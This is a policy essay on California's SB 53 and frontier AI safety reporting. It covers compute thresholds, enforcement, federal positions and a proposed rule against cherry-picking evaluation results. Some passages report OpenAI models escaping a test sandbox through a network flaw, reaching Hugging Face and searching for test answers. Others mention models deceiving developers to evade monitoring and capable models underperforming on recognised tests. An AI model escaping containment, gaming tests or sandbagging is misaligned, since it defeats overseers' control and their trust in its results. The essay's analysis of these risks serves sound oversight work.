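Under SB 53, a developer must count the computing power used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes it makes to the model. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the company then trains the same model with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version becomes a frontier model under the law.

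Anthropic's figures may already include most of the computing power that the law counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figures cover reinforcement learning. But 机器之心 described them as computing power for a single training run, and the law's total could be higher for a model built on an older one. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to publish figures for each model and its predecessors.

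The law is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model benefits from the computing power that went into the larger one, but the developer has not modified the larger model. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, but the EU's AI Act explicitly counts computing power used to generate artificial training data.

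Anthropic is almost certainly still a frontier developer, because a developer qualifies once it starts training a single large enough model. An outside commenter in backslashN's thread guesses that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, are above the threshold, while several older Opus models are below it.

A smaller model from the same company still escapes most of the law:

- The company doesn't have to publish a report when it releases the model.
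- It doesn't have to send the state summaries of risk from using the model internally.
- The state encourages reports of critical safety incidents involving the model but doesn't require them.
- The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover the model.

The whistleblower chapter is an exception because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a broad term for general-purpose AI with no computing threshold. A covered employee at Anthropic could therefore report a danger from a smaller model and still be protected. The company may also have to keep any promises about smaller models that it included in its framework, since the law penalises large developers for not following their own frameworks.

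There is no sign that Anthropic has used the threshold to avoid reporting. It has published long system cards for major models in 2026, including Opus 5.5, but has not said which of these models the law covers. The cards may be voluntary for some models, in which case another company could stop publishing them without breaking SB 53.

More efficient training will widen the gap. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds, a developer could replace a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with an equally capable one trained with 8 × 10²⁵. The law would cover only the first, although both would be equally useful to an attacker.

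Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is above the computing-power threshold, because the release report doesn't have to state how much computing power the developer used. The Legislature seems to have foreseen part of this problem, since it ordered California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether people outside the company can verify them. Lawmakers would have to change the law for any recommended updates to take effect.

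The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU rules would therefore cover many models that fall just below California's threshold, if their developers offered them in Europe.

### What has California enforced?

The biggest early test of the law was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking skill. The models used an unknown flaw in OpenAI's network to reach the internet, then searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own testing.

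State officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

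Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category, deception of the developer by a model, could plausibly have applied. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" such deception. KQED treats the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. Even then, the state would have had to show that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe and that the models used deception, and breaking through a technical flaw isn't obviously deceptive.

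OpenAI told the public about the hack and said it had also spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, though SB 53 required neither. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may have kept them quiet, and the public would not necessarily find out which under the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over internal records that no system card contains, so it could reveal far more about the company's testing than the reporting law does.

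California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These allegations remain unproven. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53, so the suit alone doesn't show that the state has enforced that reporting law.

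In February 2026, seven months before its complaint about Astra, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

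OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model had a high cyber rating and could also work independently for long periods. It did not think this model could work that way.

The argument shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow. If the wording is vague, a company can later choose the reading that suits it, even in good faith. The exemption for good-faith statements wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not breaches of a framework. But the attorney general would first have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

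SB 53 gives the Astra complaint more force than the 2025 complaints about missing cards. If OpenAI's framework required an assessment of loss of control before release, OpenAI may have broken the publication rule by leaving a completed assessment out of the release report, or it may have failed to follow its own framework by never doing one. Outsiders can ask the state to investigate without knowing which happened, but they do need to know that Astra is above the computing threshold and what the framework required.

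Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks must contain. The state has already begun to add to the law. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed bills that set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models and a register of AI auditors. In September 2026, he ordered agencies to develop further rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The mandatory testing described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) is a recommendation and not yet law.

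### The federal position

The federal government briefly imposed a broader reporting duty on AI developers than California does now. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to require information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Until officials wrote testing guidance, companies had to report the results of *any* adversarial tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities.

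The word "any" extended the requirement to tests outside a company's own framework. The order came closer than any earlier American rule to requiring the missing list of results, at least for those dangers. But companies reported to the government, not to the public. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finalised the proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

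The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so it did not replace that duty. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Dario Amodei has since proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

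Bills in Congress would add federal AI rules or suspend state ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A House bill from the same month, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would suspend many state AI rules for five years.

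In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

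SB 53 does not apply where Congress overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter as companies do more secret work for the government. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's, if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A federal law that simply suspended state rules would not have to replace them with anything as strict. Developers would then have no legal duty in California to publish risk results at release, and the public would again depend on the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024.

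## What reporting rule would prevent cherry-picking?

The laws in California, New York and the European Union leave developers many ways to select results. A stricter rule would have to address all of them, because a developer that can't use one can use another. For example, a developer that must publish every result can run fewer tests, and if certain tests are required, it can run them badly. A rule with nine parts would cover the main forms of selection.

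| Part of the rule | Selection it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum set of tests for the gravest risks | Not testing for a danger, or testing only where the model looks safe | Fixed tests go out of date |
| Registration of planned tests and main measures | Choosing the measure after seeing the scores | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Publishing the best of many runs and dropping the rest | Record-keeping |
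| Results for the strongest version, before and after safeguards | Weak elicitation; passing off refusal as inability | Expensive work with a dangerous version |
| Deadlines triggered by internal use as well as release | Delay; silence about unreleased models | Rushed reports; clues for rivals |
| Notice of a changed scale, with results on the old one | Moving a threshold that the model has crossed | Keeping old tests running |
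| Full data for a regulator or auditor, who reviews public redactions | Reframing; using secrecy to hide bad results | Leaks |
| Protection for staff who report omissions | Keeping runs out of the log | Investigating mistaken reports |
| Penalties that grow with revenue | Treating a fine as a business expense | More legal disputes |

### Registering a test before the model exists

Developers may be tempted to run a quick test and register it only after seeing the score. Requiring them to file their test plan before the model exists would prevent this.

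Researchers who use language models to analyse data can also cherry-pick, by trying different models and prompts until one gives the result they want. This is a form of p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a trial of one defence. The researchers first applied 11 set-ups to 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026, they registered their data, set-ups, measures and rules for excluding results. They then ran the main analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, and repeated it on five later ones.

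A developer could file its test plan before starting a training run. Outsiders know when a model such as xAI's Grok 4.20 was released but not when its training began, so an auditor would have to check records of computer use to confirm that the developer filed the plan first. If the plan revealed a sensitive threat, the developer could give it to the regulator under seal and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

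*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes a timestamped plan stating what a test will measure, what claim it should support, and how its designers will choose or exclude tasks. Developers would still need unplanned tests when a model surprised them, but they would label those results exploratory.

### Counting the runs

Developers test almost continuously during training, so a log needs a clear definition of a run. One workable definition is one checkpoint scored on one test with one set-up. The set-up includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and active safeguards, so adding a tool and testing again counts as a new run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that journal reviewers ask researchers how many configurations they tested.

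Scores that software records every few hours could share one entry giving the dates, the number of scores and their range. Even so, the number of results grows quickly. The p-hacking study had 308 combinations of 14 existing models, 11 set-ups and two tasks. Most readers would want one line per task showing the spread of results, while an auditor would want all 308.

Testing software could write the log itself and prevent anyone from deleting entries. Abandoned runs would stay in the log with the reason they were abandoned, such as a crash or faulty questions. An auditor could look for missing runs by checking the log against records of computer use. If a developer left 10 of its 200 runs out of the log, an auditor who picked 30 of the 200 at random from the computing records would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the missing ten. Employees might also know of unlogged runs,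 so the rule should protect anyone who works on testing, including people without formal responsibility for safety.

### Deadlines, secrets and fines

An internal model has no launch date, and its developer may keep changing it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report over a section in the next system card, which might cover only the internal work that went into the released model. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that "significant change" still needs a definition and that frequent reporting could lead companies to rush.

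When developers test whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting these tests, recommends that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its public report.

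Fines have to be large because many violations will go undiscovered. If hiding a result lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost it $300 million, and the chance of discovery is one in five, the fine must be at least $1.5 billion to remove the expected gain. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

*Damages and Materiality* (2024) summarises a result by Dye that higher damages can reduce disclosure. If a seller must compensate buyers for withholding bad news, buyers don't mark down a silent seller's price as much, so the seller has less reason to disclose. Schantl and Wagenhofer later found that higher damages do not have this effect when the harm to the seller's reputation outweighs the buyers' sense of being insured. Fines paid to the state should largely avoid the problem, because they don't compensate buyers.

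### What outsiders would learn

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints of a new model and makes 40 test runs. It starts using the second checkpoint for its own research on 1 March and releases the third on 1 July. The developer's safety framework sets an alert level, a score that calls for closer study.

| Checkpoint | Runs | Runs above the alert level | Abandoned runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 2 |
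| Second, used internally | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Third, released | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Ten runs on the third checkpoint had safeguards on, and all stayed below the alert level. The two runs without safeguards went above it. The developer puts the ten reassuring results in its system card.

| | Free-form system card | Duty to publish a summary | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Ten reported, total unknown | Whatever the developer includes | All 40, with reasons for the five abandoned |
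| Runs above the alert level | None reported | Perhaps a remark that some scores were high | Nine |
| Released model without safeguards | Nothing | Perhaps a sentence | Both runs went above the level |
| Model used internally | Nothing | A confidential summary for the state | Seven of 20 runs went above the level |
| First report | 1 July | About 1 June for the state, 1 July for the public | 1 March for the regulator, with a public summary soon after |

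The free-form card is accurate, but its readers would not know that the developer had spent four months using a version that often exceeded its own alert level.

Nine high scores out of 40 would not by themselves prove that the model was dangerous. The seven on the second checkpoint might all come from one hacking test that engineers repeated with different tools, and the log would show this. The full record could also help the developer, because outsiders could see that the model scored high without safeguards and stayed below the alert level with them. That is better evidence for the safeguards than ten low scores alone.

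### Which documented cases would the rule have caught?

Deadlines would have made the most difference. Google, OpenAI and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research and Grok 4, respectively, weeks before publishing any safety documents for them. The full rule would have required a report on each by its release date at the latest. It would also have required OpenAI to report on the models that attacked Hugging Face if the company was already using them for its own work.

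A rule requiring a minimum set of tests would have made OpenAI report results for GPT-4.1, though a sensible version might let the company rely on tests of a stronger model. The rule would also require DeepSeek to explain its blank entries in the Future of Life Institute's audits, if the law covered the company. Meta would have had to test Llama 3.1 without its safety training and publish the scores and number of participants from its weapons-planning trial.

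OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking score after publication. Registration would have settled in advance which reasoning level counted for that score. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it would have had to announce the change of scale and publish at least one more round of results on the old one. An auditor with full data could have read the outside testers' findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google left out of its model card. The employees who spoke anonymously about models that were hard to contain could have given a regulator the test names and failure rates.

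Unless the rule covered ordinary performance scores, a log would not have revealed the 27 private variants that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena. Covering those scores would add many records for little safety benefit, and consumer law already deals with misleading advertising.

Even the full rule would not have covered OpenAI's Five Levels paper, which proposed a scale and was not a test that the rule required. The rule also would not have forced Google DeepMind to publish the research paper that one employee said the company had blocked, though the log would have listed any tests in that paper that concerned a covered risk.

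### Would developers stop looking?

If a company must publish whatever it finds, it may prefer not to investigate. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about reviews of internal safety practices, and Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) analyses it for products in general.

In a simple example, 100 developers can each run a safety trial that is equally likely to reassure or alarm their customers. Publishing a reassuring result raises a developer's profits by $10 million, and publishing an alarming one lowers them by the same amount. The trial costs $2 million for half the developers and $8 million for the other half.

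If developers may stay silent, they publish good news and hide bad news, so the trial is worth about $5 million to them on average. The 50 developers with cheap trials run them. If developers must publish anything they find, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so the trial is worth nothing to them and nobody pays for it.

| Rule | Trials | Reassuring results published | Alarming results published | Cost of trials |
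|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers may stay silent | 50 | 25 | 0 | $100 million |
| Developers must publish anything they find | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Developers must run the trial and publish | 100 | 50 | 50 | $500 million |

The effect is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's full model. A company that knows its product's risks can set a better price, so some companies still investigate when they have to disclose. But fewer investigate than when disclosure is voluntary, and either rule can turn out better for society. Polinsky and Shavell note that the conflict would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing.

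In practice, regulators can require only the tests they think of. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that they don't have to test how long the brake cables last.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to disclosure. In its model, requiring sellers to disclose information is desirable. AI developers that sell access to their models are sellers in this sense. Buyers may need the freedom to stay silent, because otherwise they might not bother to gather useful information.

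Shavell assumed that buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). In their example, a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that water underneath threatens the foundations, and may choose not to hire a surveyor if the findings must be disclosed. Similarly, a developer whose early checkpoints score alarmingly high on a cheap biology benchmark has the most reason to skip an expensive trial with novices. The minimum set of tests should therefore make the expensive test compulsory after a high score on the cheap one.

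Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled the choice of reporting rule for drug trials. They found that a compulsory registry alone discourages trials without ending selective reporting. Adding a database of results reveals every trial and its outcome, even if posting is voluntary, because readers assume that a registered trial with no posted results went badly. However, companies also run fewer trials.

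Dahm and colleagues also found that a voluntary results database without a registry would work even better if readers were sophisticated enough. Such readers would know when to expect a trial and would treat missing results as bad news, so companies would run trials to avoid that suspicion. But the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment often trusted silence too much, and readers of system cards rarely know which trials to expect. For less sophisticated readers, Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to combining the compulsory registry with the database.

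*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a 2009 result by Henry, in which someone whose research is hidden may do more of it to overcome the audience's suspicion that the published findings are selective. A disclosure duty might therefore lead developers to drop some of the tests they run today.

A disclosure duty would probably discourage a test less if developers had other uses for it. They need coding and hacking scores to improve and sell their models, so they are unlikely to stop measuring those skills. They would be more likely to drop trials that measure how much a model helps human participants with weapons-related tasks, because these are expensive and do little to sell the model. Lawmakers who could make only a few tests compulsory should start with these trials.

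### Gaming, small firms and paperwork

Companies can prepare for a required test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions testing for its diesel cars. An AI developer could train a model on the required questions, and a capable model might recognise the test and underperform. To limit this, regulators could keep some questions secret, replace them often, and let auditors choose the checkpoint and set-up.

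The burden on small firms depends on whom the rule covers. In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare most start-ups but also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal reporting to come at the start, when a developer makes an inventory of its models, but they don't estimate it.

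Keeping more records also gives attackers more to steal. A log of test names, dates and scores would be much less useful to them than the model's answers to weapons questions, so the answers could stay on the developer's premises, where auditors could read them.

A developer could also complete every form and still misjudge its model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may treat a list of suggested disclosures as the most they need to disclose. They discuss a proposal to match a report's depth to the change in risk, so that a developer would write a full argument after a jump in ability but only a short confirmation after a quarter with little change. The interpretation items in McCaslin and colleagues' checklist, such as what evidence would have changed the conclusion, would let an auditor question the developer's reasoning as well as any missing paperwork.

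### How do the current proposals compare?

Anthropic's June framework includes several of the nine parts. Developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish a summary of the results. Every six months, they would publish a risk report giving a "representative picture" of what they know about their models' dangerous capabilities. An independent evaluator would read the full report and publish a review, including a judgement of the redactions. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and contracts could not stop staff from reporting dangers to the authorities.

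A developer with 40 results could not honestly present the ten most reassuring ones as representative. But the framework doesn't include a log or require developers to register tests, so the evaluator might not know to ask about the other 30. The six-month schedule also leaves gaps. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, there is about a one-in-three chance that no risk report will fall due during that time.

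Anthropic also proposes that, despite any redactions, readers of the public report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about risk as someone with all the information. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic show how hard this standard would be to meet, although it covers developers' own risk reports, not those by evaluators.

Also in June, Amodei argued that it was time to "go beyond transparency" and regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His November proposals are stricter on timing than the June framework. They would require a risk assessment every time a company begins training or internally deploys a new frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the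 models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release. Developers would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes common standards of evidence, so that one country can use another's test results. Government testing would take some choices away from developers, but the public would benefit directly only if the government published the results. The paper's executive summary doesn't propose a log of companies' own test runs. It does propose separate limits on AI systems that conduct AI research without human direction.

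Researchers have written more detailed reporting rules than the companies have. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers each reported test in detail but doesn't cover the tests a developer leaves out. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions about internal models, such as how their abilities differ from those of public models and how much of the work on training new models is reviewed by a human expert. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers without access to the models.

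Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. They disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the state's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the work, but there are few experts on frontier AI regulation, and the companies hire many of them.

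Critics doubt that companies should set the standard. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will draw rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the country needs AI expertise "not owned by AI companies".

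Anthropic publishes risk reports and system cards and pays for some outside review, so parts of its framework would cost it less than they would a rival starting from nothing. But revenue-based fines and a government power to block models would restrict Anthropic too, so the proposals are hard to dismiss as self-serving. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

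Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Cohen expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.
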